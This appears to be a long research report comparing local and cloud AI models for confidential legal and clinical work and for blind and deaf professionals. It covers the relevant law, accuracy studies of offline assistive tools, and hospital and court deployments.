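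Keeping confidential files on a local drive isn't enough to comply with a protective order if an AI program linked to an outside service can read them. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided on 2 December 2026, a man without a lawyer gave Codex, an OpenAI program linked to his ChatGPT account, access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential documents. He conceded that the program had reviewed an expert's report, but argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files had stayed on his own drive. The judge held that giving the program access amounted to submitting the files (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). The judge also held that he had broken the protective order by not first certifying in writing the program's deletion, access and security safeguards. A model that sends nothing out poses a much smaller risk, but a lawyer under an order like this would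 be wise to certify its safeguards too.

### What clinicians may send to a processor

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), a US law, lets a clinic send identifiable patient information to an outside company, including a cloud AI provider, that processes it on the clinic's behalf. The clinic needs a business associate agreement with the company. This contract limits what the company may do with the information, requires it to protect the information and report breaches, and binds its subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, the company must return or destroy the information if feasible. The patient doesn't have to consent when the purpose is treatment.

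A doctor who dictates notes to a cloud service under such an agreement can therefore comply with HIPAA. If she pastes the same notes into a consumer chatbot without one, she has probably made an unlawful disclosure, even if the company deletes everything an hour later. Encryption doesn't remove the need for an agreement. Under 2016 guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, a cloud company is a business associate even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key. By that reasoning, a host using confidential computing needs an agreement too.

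With a local model, the clinic doesn't need an agreement with the developer. Under the Department's guidance, a company that only supplies software isn't a business associate if it has no access to patient information. The clinic still has to assess the risks, control who can use the machine and keep records of activity on systems that hold patient data. If a doctor installs a model on her own laptop without telling the clinic, the clinic may be unable to do any of this.

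She could also remove identifying details first. HIPAA stops applying once a clinic has removed 18 types of identifier, including names, most dates and full-face photographs, and knows of no way to identify the patient from what remains. Identifiers are easier to remove from a spreadsheet than from a dictated story about a patient's life, and the image-masking tests described earlier show that software can miss names.

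Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) starts from a stricter position, prohibiting the processing of health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers medical care by people bound to professional secrecy. A hospital can then use an outside processor under a written contract that limits it to the hospital's instructions, controls its use of subcontractors and requires it to delete or return the data when the service ends. Large-scale processing of health data also requires an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to patients. Sending the data to a country outside the European Economic Area needs a further legal basis, such as a European Commission decision that the country's protection is adequate.

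Individual countries can add conditions. France requires companies that host health data for others to be certified. Germany requires a recognised security attestation for cloud processing in its public health-insurance system and limits where the processing can take place. German criminal law also punishes doctors and lawyers who reveal secrets, but since 2017 it has let them share what an outside service provider needs to know if they bind the provider to secrecy. These rules limit which cloud services can be used, but they don't require everyone to work offline.

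UK data-protection law closely resembles the GDPR. British clinicians also owe patients a common-law duty of confidence, which usually allows them to share information for a patient's own care when the patient would expect it. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, tools that turn consultations into notes, calls for a data-protection impact assessment and a clinical safety assessment. A hospital that runs its scribe locally would avoid sending patient data outside the hospital, but it would still have to show that the notes were safe to use.

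### When a court wants the logs

Even if a contract bars a host from using a client's file for its own purposes, a court can still order the host to keep the file or hand it over.

In May 2025 a judge in the copyright litigation brought against OpenAI by The New York Times and others ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI said the order applied to the consumer and Team versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary use of its programming interface, but not to business customers on the Enterprise plan or those with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but it retained some of what it had already saved.

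The same case then led to a demand for the conversations themselves. National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) mentions a ruling that made it likely OpenAI would have to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs. OpenAI was to remove identifying details first, but a lawyer's description of an unusual merger might reveal the parties without naming them. Rakoff cited a January 2026 decision in that litigation to support the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily give to a company that keeps them.

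Zero data retention protects against this kind of demand because a host can't hand over what it never stored. It protects past requests better than future ones, since a court can order a company to start keeping records. The 2025 order exempted zero-retention customers, but a later order might not. A business associate agreement can't block such an order either, because HIPAA allows disclosures that a court has expressly authorised.

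Whether AI conversations can be obtained also depends on who is asking for them. In *Assini*, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI, rather than the defendant, for every prompt, upload and answer he had used to draft his filings, but the judge quashed the subpoena. In *United States v. Kim*, a federal criminal case, the defendant invoked privilege to stop a warrant for his ChatGPT conversations, and the judge rejected the attempt in June 2026. Roth and Wexler explain that privilege generally can't prevent a valid search, although it can limit what investigators may read afterwards. Demands of this kind seem to be increasing. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on "a growing number of Americans" whose chatbot conversations have become public in court.

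If a lawyer runs the model locally, no host is involved, so an opponent has to ask her for her records. She therefore learns about the demand and can object before anyone reads them. A court can still order her to produce what is on her laptop, and police with a warrant can seize it.

Keeping no records doesn't always solve that problem. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling that the prompts an expert's team used to choose documents for her were part of the basis for her opinions, and so subject to disclosure. Nobody had kept a complete record of them. Robinson's *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (2026) reports that a US Justice Department memorandum of 3 December 2026 tells prosecutors to consider whether a company can reconstruct what its AI did and justify its use of zero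 data retention. The memorandum creates no new legal duties, but a company that deletes everything may find it harder to defend itself. A firm whose local model keeps no history could have the same difficulty.

### When only a local model will do

For most client files and patient notes, a suitable contract can satisfy the bar's requirement of reasonable care, HIPAA's requirement for a business associate agreement, and the European rules on processors. It can even satisfy a protective order like the one in Colorado. A lawyer or clinician who chooses a local model in these cases is adding protection that the law doesn't require.

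Under the commentary on Model Rule 1.6, clients may require stricter security than the rule itself does. A company negotiating a takeover, for example, might forbid its lawyers to send anything to an outside AI service. A hospital or government department can impose the same restriction on its staff. Such instructions apply however good the cloud host's terms are.

Court orders can have the same effect, even if they never mention AI. The original protective order in Morgan prohibited disclosure "in any fashion" except in a few listed circumstances, and Dominguez Braswell noted that sending documents to an AI provider that stores them might already have violated it. Sealed filings raise a similar question, because the judge may not have allowed a cloud host to see them. A lawyer who needs AI to read such a document should keep it on a machine she controls until the judge gives permission to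 do otherwise.

In patent cases, a protective order may let the other side's lawyers inspect secret source code only on a computer without internet access, in a secured room, and forbid them to copy it. A blind lawyer couldn't move the code to her laptop, even to have a local model read it. She would need the court or her opponent to allow a screen reader, and perhaps a model, on the inspection computer.

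Local use is also safer when a client mainly fears that someone will obtain the file from the host, as in a dispute with a government that could serve the host with a warrant. It may be the only practical way for a sole practitioner to use AI if they can't get the contract that an order requires.

None of these situations requires open weights, since a closed model running on the lawyer's laptop would also comply. A firm that can't send documents outside can still monitor its staff's use of the model.

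## How well do offline assistive tools work?

Offline tools can read clear print and roughly describe pictures. They make more mistakes than cloud tools, and blind users often can't tell when the output is wrong. The smallest models perform worst, as a popular screen reader's developers found when they tried to give one to all their users.

### What happened when NVDA tried it

NVDA is a free Windows screen reader developed by NV Access. In 2025 its developers wrote a feature to describe images without an internet connection. *Support image descriptions using local AI model*, the note attached to the code, explains why. Existing tools sent images over the internet, which raised privacy concerns, caused delays and could cost money. Many NVDA users, especially in developing regions, also had poor connections or old computers.

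Old computers need a small model, so the developers chose vit-gpt2-image-captioning, which joins an image-reading component to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. On 3 October 2025, Christensen invited users to try it in a test release (*NVDA 64-bit with on-device image description alpha build now available*, 2025). After downloading about 230 megabytes, they could press a key combination to hear a short description of an image in English. Sean Budd, also of NV Access, told testers that a local model was free, needed no account and never sent their data to a third party, but he knew of no clear accuracy figure for this model.

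One tester gave an offline tool an image he had received on WhatsApp, and it described the image as "A man looking at his cellphone". Be My AI, which runs in the cloud, told him that the same image was a screenshot of Facebook and read him the post, a warning that people were throwing rocks at cars from a bridge. The offline tool told another tester that his desktop was an advertisement for a Korean fashion show, and it described a web page as a blue water bottle.

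NVDA's *Add warnings to AI image descriptions* acknowledges that the model tended to hallucinate, especially on anything other than a photograph. The developer who made the change called the output "AI slop". NVDA's developers added "Could be" to the start of each description and warned users not to rely on the feature in high-stakes situations.

In January 2026, replying to Çiçek's (2026) *Inquiry about on-device AI image description feature in 2026.1 Alpha*, Budd confirmed that the feature would not be in version 2026.1 because of the quality of the descriptions and "significant lag". Lag is a serious fault in a screen reader because a blind person uses it to operate the whole computer. When the new version came out in May, Christensen (2026) wrote in *In-Process is out* that, in all their feedback, testers had called the descriptions very poor and inaccurate. He also mentioned the large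 download and a slower start-up.

NV Access still wants to offer on-device image description, which its *NVDA Roadmap* for 2026 lists as a long-term priority. The goal is short phrases such as "a man holding a hat", with detailed descriptions left to add-ons that use cloud models. Better on-device text recognition is a medium-term priority, and would probably be more useful to a blind lawyer with a scanned contract.

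NVDA's experience is weak evidence against local models in general. Qwen3.8 27B, the laptop model described earlier, takes up about 70 times as much space as the one tried in NVDA. But NV Access needs a model small enough to run on its users' oldest computers, and it hasn't yet found one that describes images well.

### Connecting NVDA to a larger model

People with better computers can connect NVDA to a larger model themselves. Teh (2023) wrote an add-on that links NVDA to llama.cpp, a program for running open-weight models on ordinary machines. The user can ask for a description of an image and then ask follow-up questions, such as whether there is a signature at the bottom. Teh tested it with LLaVA-1.5, an early open-weight vision-language model. The user has to download and start llama.cpp and the model separately.

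A newer add-on, Private Eye, describes the screen continuously through Ollama. If the computer has a powerful enough graphics card, it can use Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, without sending any data off the machine. Its developer, who posts as pixelate, had an AI coding tool write it and doubted that it was good enough for NVDA's add-on store.

Setting up these tools can be the hardest part. The DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, has a tool called Fido AI that can use local models. Its guide, *Getting started using local models with Fido AI*, describes 8 gigabytes of graphics memory as a good starting point and recommends 16 or more for the more capable models. It also warns that the Ollama and LM Studio windows work poorly with a screen reader, so it has readers control Ollama by typing commands instead. In *AI content describer add-on no longer describing images*,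 Iqbal (2026) asked other NVDA users for help after his usual cloud-based add-on stopped working. He had installed Ollama as a replacement but couldn't get image descriptions from the local models either.

DAISY recommends local models for confidential documents and for tasks where "good enough" quality is acceptable. It recommends hosted models for work that needs the highest quality, and notes that local models are worse at converting PDFs and handling long documents. These recommendations conflict for the lawyer, because a contract is confidential but often long, and a wrong figure in it can be expensive.

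### Small models on phones

A phone can run a better model than the one NVDA tried, though it may take half a minute to describe a picture. In *Towards Blind and Low-Vision Accessibility of Lightweight VLMs and Custom LLM-Evals*, Baghel, Rathore and colleagues (2025) tested the 500-million and 2.2-billion-parameter versions of SmolVLM2, an open-weight vision-language model. They gave each version three or four frames from each of 498 indoor and 423 outdoor video clips and asked for descriptions suited to blind viewers. A larger model wrote reference descriptions, and another model scored SmolVLM2's descriptions against them.

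The smaller SmolVLM2 scored 3.0 indoors and 3.1 outdoors for accuracy about positions and distances, on a scale from 1 to 10. The larger one did slightly better, at 3.5 and 3.4, but was much slower. On an Android phone with 6 gigabytes of memory, a compressed copy of the smaller model took 30 seconds to produce a description, and a compressed copy of the larger one took more than three minutes. Without compression, the larger model took 33 minutes.

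In *Small yet Assistive*, Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (2026) retrained the 500-million-parameter version for people with low vision. They had Gemma 4 31B, a model about 60 times larger, describe 9,646 videos in the style of professional audio description, and trained the small model to imitate those descriptions. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely when a program scores them highly. The program gave points for words such as "left" and "ahead", for distances in metres and for warnings that also appeared in the reference description. Finally, they trained the model on 50 selected descriptions, which restored some of the general detail that reinforcement learning had removed.

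The paper's summary emphasises relative gains, the largest of which is 101.5%. The absolute scores show how low the starting point was:

| Test | Before retraining | After | Relative gain | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 32.5% | 65.5% | 101.5% | 88.6% |
| Answering questions about that text | 37.8% | 54.5% | 44.2% | 81.1% |
| Describing where things are, out of 10 | 3.21 | 3.83 | 19.3% | 5.43 |
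| Describing people and their interactions, out of 10 | 3.30 | 3.79 | 14.8% | 3.51 |

The text-reading score gives partial credit for near misses, so it isn't the share of texts the model read correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an ordinary open-weight model with six times as many parameters, read text much better without special training for blind users. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 1.5 gigabytes, which a recent phone can hold. Choudhary and colleagues calculated that it also needed less than half as much computation as their model. For reading documents, a somewhat larger model therefore looks like a better choice than a retrained tiny one.

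The training also made the model's descriptions sound more certain. The scoring program deducted points for hedges such as "appears to be", whereas NVDA's developers had added a hedge to every description. The retrained model scored 100% for mentioning distances, up from 45%, but that test only checked for keywords. In the published examples, most of the furniture is "approximately 1 meter" away. When another model graded the descriptions for accuracy, the score rose from 1.1 to only 2.4 out of 10. Coverage of steps and other changes in level, which can injure someone, rose from 4% to 5%.

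The finished model took up 442 megabytes on a mid-range Samsung phone and needed 27 seconds per image because the software couldn't use the phone's graphics chip. The same model took 2.4 seconds on a Mac. Twenty sighted people watched five demonstration videos and rated the model 4.1 out of 5 on average, but Choudhary and colleagues say it isn't reliable enough for blind people to navigate with on their own.

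Phones do better when each model has one narrow job. *VisionAId* (Florea and Spînu, 2026) describes an Android app with six small models, totalling about 210 megabytes, that estimate distances, recognise faces, find the user's own belongings and count Romanian banknotes. The banknote model was right in 97.5% of its identifications and found 92.5% of the notes in a set of 106. After calibration, distance estimates were within a centimetre at up to three metres, but the only phone tested was a high-end one.

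Florea and Spînu gave up on local models for describing whole scenes. The ones they considered produced generic English captions of five to seven words, about as much as NVDA's did. Instead, the app offers to send the picture to Gemini Flash, Google's cloud model, which replies in one to three seconds. Florea and Spînu call the cloud model optional, but if something stays very close to the camera for a second and a half, the app automatically sends Gemini a frame and asks how to get past the obstacle. Holding the phone over a confidential letter might therefore send an image of it to Google.

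### A larger model on a laptop

A model running on a laptop comes closer to the performance of cloud models. In *OpenGlass*, Li and Yao (2026) mounted a cheap camera on a pair of glasses and sent its pictures over Wi-Fi to a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. The laptop ran MiniCPM-V 4.5, an open-weight model compressed to 4 bits. Li and Yao asked this model and two cloud models 120 questions about pictures from the camera. An answer scored 2 points if it was right and useful, 1 if it was partly right or safely declined to answer, and 0 if it was wrong or unsafe.

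MiniCPM-V averaged 1.33 points, compared with 1.41 for Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max and 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It typically began speaking after one second, while Qwen-VL-Max took two and Gemini took five. The speed comparison put Gemini at a disadvantage because Li and Yao reached it through a VPN.

The averages conceal some poor results. Li and Yao counted 89% of the laptop's answers as usable, but that includes refusals. The model declined all 30 times it was asked to find an object, so it scored 100% for usable answers on that task. It never declined to read a sign, and it was confidently wrong about 9 of the 24 signs and 4 of the 6 QR codes. A closely related model read signs even worse when Li and Yao let it reason before answering. They don't break down the cloud models' results by task, so Gemini may have misread just as many signs.

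None of these four projects tested its system with blind users, but two other studies used photographs that blind people had taken. In *Benchmarking and Evaluating Generative Large Vision Language Models Against Traditional OCR*, Mills, a student at the University of Delaware, compared vision-language models with older text-recognition software on such photographs. Mills reports that the newer models did significantly better than Apple's software and Tesseract, a free program, and thinks that a small open model retrained for the task could rival a proprietary one.

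*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou et al., 2025) tested nine open-weight models on questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. Scores ranged from 40% to 76%, and the two best models had been trained on material from the same collection. When the researchers translated the questions into 34 other languages, the best score was 45%. These models may therefore be much less useful to a blind lawyer who works in Greek or Polish than to one who works in English.

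### Cloud tools make mistakes too

Large models also make more mistakes when photographs are blurred or badly framed. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people and then tested four models on 1,859 photographs that blind people had taken of household products. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, identified 98% of products in clear photographs, 75% when the photograph had a quality problem such as blur, bad framing or rotation, and 69% when it had more than one. Curved labels and nutrition facts panels also caused errors. The two open-weight models, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, were too large for most laptops and less accurate than GPT-4.1 on the poor photographs.

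A document scanner avoids most of these problems, so the lawyer's contract is more like the clear photographs. But the 98% figure doesn't apply to it, because naming a cereal is much easier than transcribing ten pages without a mistake. A doctor photographing a pill bottle is worse off. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 265 photographs that blind people took of medicine packages, of which only 46% were legible.

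In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied how 20 people, 13 of them blind and 7 with low vision, used an iPhone app in everyday life for two weeks. The app worked much like Be My AI and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants kept a diary of what they used it for, and the researchers assessed the accuracy of its descriptions and answers. The paper reports that in the team's similar earlier study with older models, only 32% of 316 descriptions fully matched what a human would have said.

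Participants in the newer study gave the app average ratings of 3.75 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 4.15 for satisfaction, according to an early analysis, *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025). Some trusted it even for advice on medicine doses.

Both studies used models that are now well behind the best. Today's cloud models probably make fewer mistakes, and Qwen3.8 27B probably beats the small models in the laboratory tests, but these researchers tested neither.

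### Mistakes the user can't see

A blind person who gets a wrong description of a picture may have nothing to check it against. Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, and a common complaint was that they struggled to check whether the AI was right. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment in which blind participants noticed only half of an object recogniser's mistakes, even after several attempts.

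What matters to the user is the number of mistakes that get through:

undetected mistakes = items read × error rate × share of mistakes the user misses

Accuracy that satisfies sighted users can be too low for blind users if they miss more of a model's mistakes. If a model misreads 4% of the 100 figures in a contract, a sighted lawyer who compares the text with the page might miss one mistake in twenty, leaving 0.2 undetected mistakes on average. A blind lawyer who misses half would be left with two, so she would need a model with a tenth of the error rate to be as safe as her colleague. These numbers are invented, except for the half, which comes from a different task.

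Some mistakes are also harder to hear than others. When older text-recognition software misreads a word, it often produces nonsense, which sounds wrong when a screen reader speaks it. A vision-language model tends to fill a gap with something plausible, so "30 days" can become "60 days" without sounding odd. Omissions can't be heard at all, and the people Garg and colleagues surveyed said missing information was the most frequent error in product descriptions. In a contract, the missing item might be a handwritten change in the margin.

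Confidentiality makes it harder to check a model's output. Someone unsure about a recipe can show it to a volunteer or try a second cloud service, but the lawyer chose a local model because she couldn't do that with the contract. She can run ordinary text-recognition software on the same page and compare the results. The two programs tend to fail in different ways, so she knows to doubt the lines where they disagree. She may still need a colleague who is allowed to see the file to check those lines.

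### What phones already offer

Many phone apps for blind people combine on-device and cloud models, which makes it hard to know whether a picture leaves the phone. Florea and Spînu reviewed the main ones. Google's Lookout uses on-device models and Gemini in the cloud. Microsoft's Seeing AI works partly offline but relies on Microsoft's servers for advanced functions. Be My AI depends entirely on the cloud. Envision, which makes an app and smart glasses, offers some functions offline and has used GPT-4o for conversation.

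Envision (2026) announced in April that it was working with Google and the chip designer Arm to use Gemma 4 to describe scenes and answer questions about images on the phone. This is a product announcement, so it doesn't show how accurate the tool is. Windows users may get something similar. Microsoft's *Enabling multimodal functionality for Phi Silica* (2025) describes adding image understanding to a small model that runs on the PC, with accessibility among the intended uses.

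On iPhones, Apple's screen reader VoiceOver can describe images using a downloaded package of about 44 megabytes, a fifth the size of NVDA's. *VoiceOver Live Recognition "Scene" Broken for Nearly 1.5 Years*, a user's post on AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products, reports that installing this package disables another feature, which describes the scene in front of the camera, until the user deletes the package. This is one person's account, but it suggests that on-device features may get less testing than their users need.

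### Captions and dictation

Speech recognition is easier to run offline than image description. OpenGlass, for instance, uses Whisper, an open-weight speech model from OpenAI, to transcribe the user's questions on the laptop. Whisper can also caption a meeting or take dictation without sending the recording anywhere.

An app may also use cloud speech recognition without making it obvious. VisionAId uses Android's speech recogniser, which can switch to Google's servers if the phone doesn't support Romanian offline. The app recognised more than 95% of simple navigation commands but only about 85% of commands that named an object. That drop could matter for dictated letters and clinical notes, which are full of names, including drug names that are unusual and easy to confuse.

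Whether a person can catch a transcription mistake depends on their disability. A sighted doctor who dictates because she can't type can read the text and correct it. A deaf doctor reading captions can't compare them with the patient's voice. She can ask the patient to repeat a sentence that makes no sense, but she has no reason to question a wrong dose in a sentence that does. A blind lawyer can have her dictation read back to her, but "principal" and "principle" will sound the same.

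### What to trust with which task

No study has compared phones, laptops and cloud models on all the tasks below. The entries for print and scenes are based mainly on the research above. Those for handwriting, charts and speech involve more guesswork, although Karamolegkou and colleagues' respondents did name handwriting as a problem, especially when it was small or messy. "Laptop" here means a laptop that can run a model with several billion parameters or more.

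| Task | Phone, offline | Laptop, offline | Cloud model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading print | Finding out what a page is; short, clear text | Clean scans, if the user checks names and figures with a second program | Clean scans, with the same checks for important figures; poor photographs remain risky |
| Handwriting | Nothing important | Noticing that there is some, and a first guess at what it says | A draft that someone who can see the page should confirm |
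| Describing a chart | Perhaps the title | The subject and printed labels, but not values estimated from the picture | The general trend and labelled values; the original data is safer |
| Describing a scene | A short caption; distances or banknotes with a specialised app | The main objects, but not signs or a safe route | A detailed description, but not a safe route |
| Transcribing speech | Simple commands and short notes | A draft of a meeting or letter, with names, numbers and doses checked | The same, probably with fewer corrections |

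## Where do law offices and hospitals run models locally, and with what results?

Hospitals have published much more about their local models than law offices have. Three European university hospitals have reported who used theirs and what went wrong, and Chinese hospitals began using the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 within weeks of its release. The best-documented legal installation is at Switzerland's highest court.

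### Courts and lawyers

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court hears between 7,000 and 8,000 appeals a year. According to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence*, the court runs its own IT and in 2025 introduced ChatTF, an internal alternative to ChatGPT. In *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court* (2026), Brunner, the court's head of IT, says that ChatTF passes prompts unaltered to two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.3 and the Swiss model Apertus. It can also send prompts to commercial models such as ChatGPT and Gemini after removing identifying details, which it restores in the answer.

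That second route is only as safe as the software that removes identifying details. The court also uses an AI model to check that judgments are anonymous before publication. Brunner reports that this model finds 92% of identifying details, missing about one in 13. Staff can catch those misses before a judgment is published. Brunner doesn't say whether ChatTF uses the same model on prompts. If it does, and misses are independent, a prompt with ten identifying details has a 55% chance of being sent with at least one still in it.

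The court gives staff access to ChatTF only after training, and a court professional decides every case. One of Brunner's rules is "No Drafting!", which presumably refers to judgments, since he lists answering emails among ChatTF's uses. He gives no error rate for its answers.

The canton of Ticino runs an Apertus-based translator in its own data centre. Staff who use an online translator such as DeepL sometimes have to remove names by hand first. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* says they don't need to do this with the local tool.

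Two large California courts are instead testing a tool that drafts orders and research memos with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the blog Abusive Discretion, which cites the news site CalMatters.

The evidence from practising lawyers is mostly one person's experiment. National Magazine's *Why some lawyers are turning off the internet to use AI* describes a Canadian lawyer running open-weight models through LM Studio on a four-year-old MacBook Pro. The models could read text files and do basic tasks with them, but not quite well enough to be a real solution. The laptop couldn't run a model large enough to read scanned documents, which make up most of the evidence that Canadian prosecutors disclose to the defence. The lawyer expects to spend about $3,000 on a machine that can. Ordinary text-recognition software might have converted many of those scans on the old laptop,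 but the article doesn't mention trying it. Many of the prosecutors, defence lawyers and private counsel the writer spoke to don't use generative AI on their case material at all.

Public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, have a strong reason to want local models because they handle large amounts of confidential evidence on small budgets. Cozier (2026), in *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data*, proposes a system inside each office that would organise body-camera footage and audio recordings. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders' views, suggests open-source models as a way to keep material confidential and avoid depending on vendors, and stresses that someone must check every output. Both describe plans for future systems. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) lists self-hosted machines on the firm's own premises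 as the first option in its *Guide technique sur l'utilisation des outils et modèles d'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

### Three European hospitals

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) reports on University Hospital Bonn. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of staff at University Medicine Magdeburg. All three teams evaluated systems that their own institutions had built.

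| Hospital | Model | Processors | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Luc, Brussels | Qwen3-235B, from Alibaba | Eight Nvidia H200s | 28 doctors for a month, then 1,028 users |
| Bonn | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | Eight Nvidia A100s | 22 radiologists for a week |
| Magdeburg | Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | One Nvidia H100 | 91 survey respondents |

Doctors at Saint-Luc open the assistant inside a patient's electronic record. The software adds the patient's medications, allergies and up to 20 documents to each question, so that the model can answer from the record rather than from its training data. It also lists the documents it used so that the doctor can check the answer. During the pilot, 18 of the 28 doctors used it daily and five stopped using it. About 74% of conversations began with a request to summarise a record, find something in it or draft a note. Most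 of the others began with a request for possible diagnoses, which is a riskier use.

The pilot provides little evidence about accuracy. Doctors rated only 47 of 815 answers, 25 favourably and 22 unfavourably, and omissions were the most common complaint. They reported one invented statement, that the team was considering palliative care. This wasn't in the notes, although the doctor said it was true. Ratings can also miss errors. One favourably rated answer assigned both parts of an eye operation to the same muscle, when the surgeon had operated on two. Griot and colleagues acknowledge that so few ratings can't show how common errors are. After the hospital opened the assistant to all its doctors, nurses and students, people gave even less feedback.

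The Bonn study asked about errors more directly. Radiologists used ten prepared prompts in their daily work, then reported any "critical error", meaning a mistake that could harm a patient if nobody corrected it. Nobody reported one in six of the tasks, including translating reports, simplifying them for patients and writing emails. The other four were less reliable:

| Task | Radiologists who used it | Who saw a critical error |
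|---|---|---|
| Writing a conclusion from the findings | 16 | 3 |
| Correcting or improving a report | 18 | 2 |
| Assigning diagnostic codes | 9 | 1 |
| Structuring a CT report | 5 | 1 |

Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is safer when it works from an existing text than when it produces new content. That fits the results for translations and conclusions, but two people saw critical errors in corrected reports, where the model also had a text to follow. The groups are too small to rank the tasks. The results also depend on the radiologists noticing errors and remembering them until the survey, and 17 of the 22 were still in training. For diagnostic codes, checking the model's answer took about as long as looking the code up.

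Bonn now offers the service to more than 10,000 employees, who must complete a course on AI before they can log in. The hospital permits the model only as an assistant, so the user remains responsible for the result.

At Magdeburg, only 322 of the 1,484 staff in the target group had registered for the platform, and 91 of those completed the survey, so the respondents were willing users. Of these, 44% said it saved them at least half an hour a week, and 60% were at least moderately satisfied with the quality of its answers. Twelve people complained of false answers, such as invented references. Some health-care staff used the model to support decisions, but they had to supply the details of a case themselves because it wasn't connected to the hospital's information system.

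None of the three hospitals reports using its local model for dictation. Grünig and colleagues list live transcription among the features staff asked for, and Nowak and colleagues mention only that open models might one day replace expensive dictation licences. The large results come from commercial-scale programmes. For example, Griot and colleagues cite an estimate that an AI scribe at Kaiser Permanente, a US health provider, saved more than 7,000 doctors 15,700 hours in total, about a minute per visit. These hospitals therefore provide no evidence that a local system would work well enough for a doctor who dictates because she can't type.

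### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. By early March, at least 300 Chinese hospitals had adopted the company's models, according to Shen in *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'*. Shen also reports that Chinese medical researchers have warned of risks to patients' safety and privacy.

*Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 58 DeepSeek systems in 48 of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals by searching the hospitals' websites and WeChat accounts. The hospitals described 37 of the systems as private installations and didn't say where the others ran. Diagnosis was the most common purpose, with 35 systems, ahead of clinical documentation, with 29. Hospitals intended 23 systems to recommend treatments or medication. The European hospitals were more cautious about such uses, and Bonn excluded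 autonomous clinical decisions.

Hospitals clearly reported testing only 21 of the 58 systems before introducing them. They gave results for 13 and didn't explain how they measured any of those results. Jiang and colleagues also reviewed 27 published studies of DeepSeek in medicine, none of which tested a system these hospitals were using. The hospitals may have done careful tests privately, but outsiders can't check them.

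"DeepSeek" can also refer to models of very different sizes. The full version has 671 billion parameters, but the company publishes distilled versions, which are smaller models trained to imitate it. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at ten hospitals outside the top 20 and found that all ten ran DeepSeek locally, eight of them in versions with 32 or 70 billion parameters. One hospital used a 32-billion-parameter version to handle documents and review contracts, and another used a 70-billion-parameter version to help improve treatment plans.

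Lv and colleagues estimate that the 32-billion-parameter version costs 100,000 to 300,000 yuan a year and the full model at least 2 million. These figures are rough. The team lists 160 gigabytes of graphics memory for the full model, but its weights alone need about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Some of the team work for Digital Health China Technologies, whose DeepSeek-based products they praise in the paper.

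### How local models compare with closed ones

Few recent studies have compared local and closed models on the same clinical task. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* compared them on radiology reports, where software has to tell "no fracture" from "fracture". The open-weight language models it tested did worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat. For a task this narrow, a hospital can avoid choosing between the two by training its own small model, which the study recommends as an efficient option for ordinary hardware.

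Zhang et al. (2026) reviewed DeepSeek's use in patient education, clinical decisions, research and other areas, and found it often competitive with closed models but inconsistent across specialties. Most of the studies they reviewed were of low quality and used simulated cases.

In older tests, large models did better at harder reasoning. Griot and colleagues cite a test on 73 real emergency cases in which OpenAI's o1 reached 97.3% diagnostic accuracy, while an open-weight Llama model did worse, mainly in planning treatment. The closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse than o1, so open weights alone don't explain the difference. All three models are now out of date.

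Training can matter more than size for routine documents. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* tested three open-weight models on writing German discharge notes from a Swiss hospital's records. Mixtral 8×7B, the smallest by total parameters, did best after training on the hospital's own material, beating larger models without that training. Doctors scored the notes without knowing which system had written them, but they often disagreed about quality.

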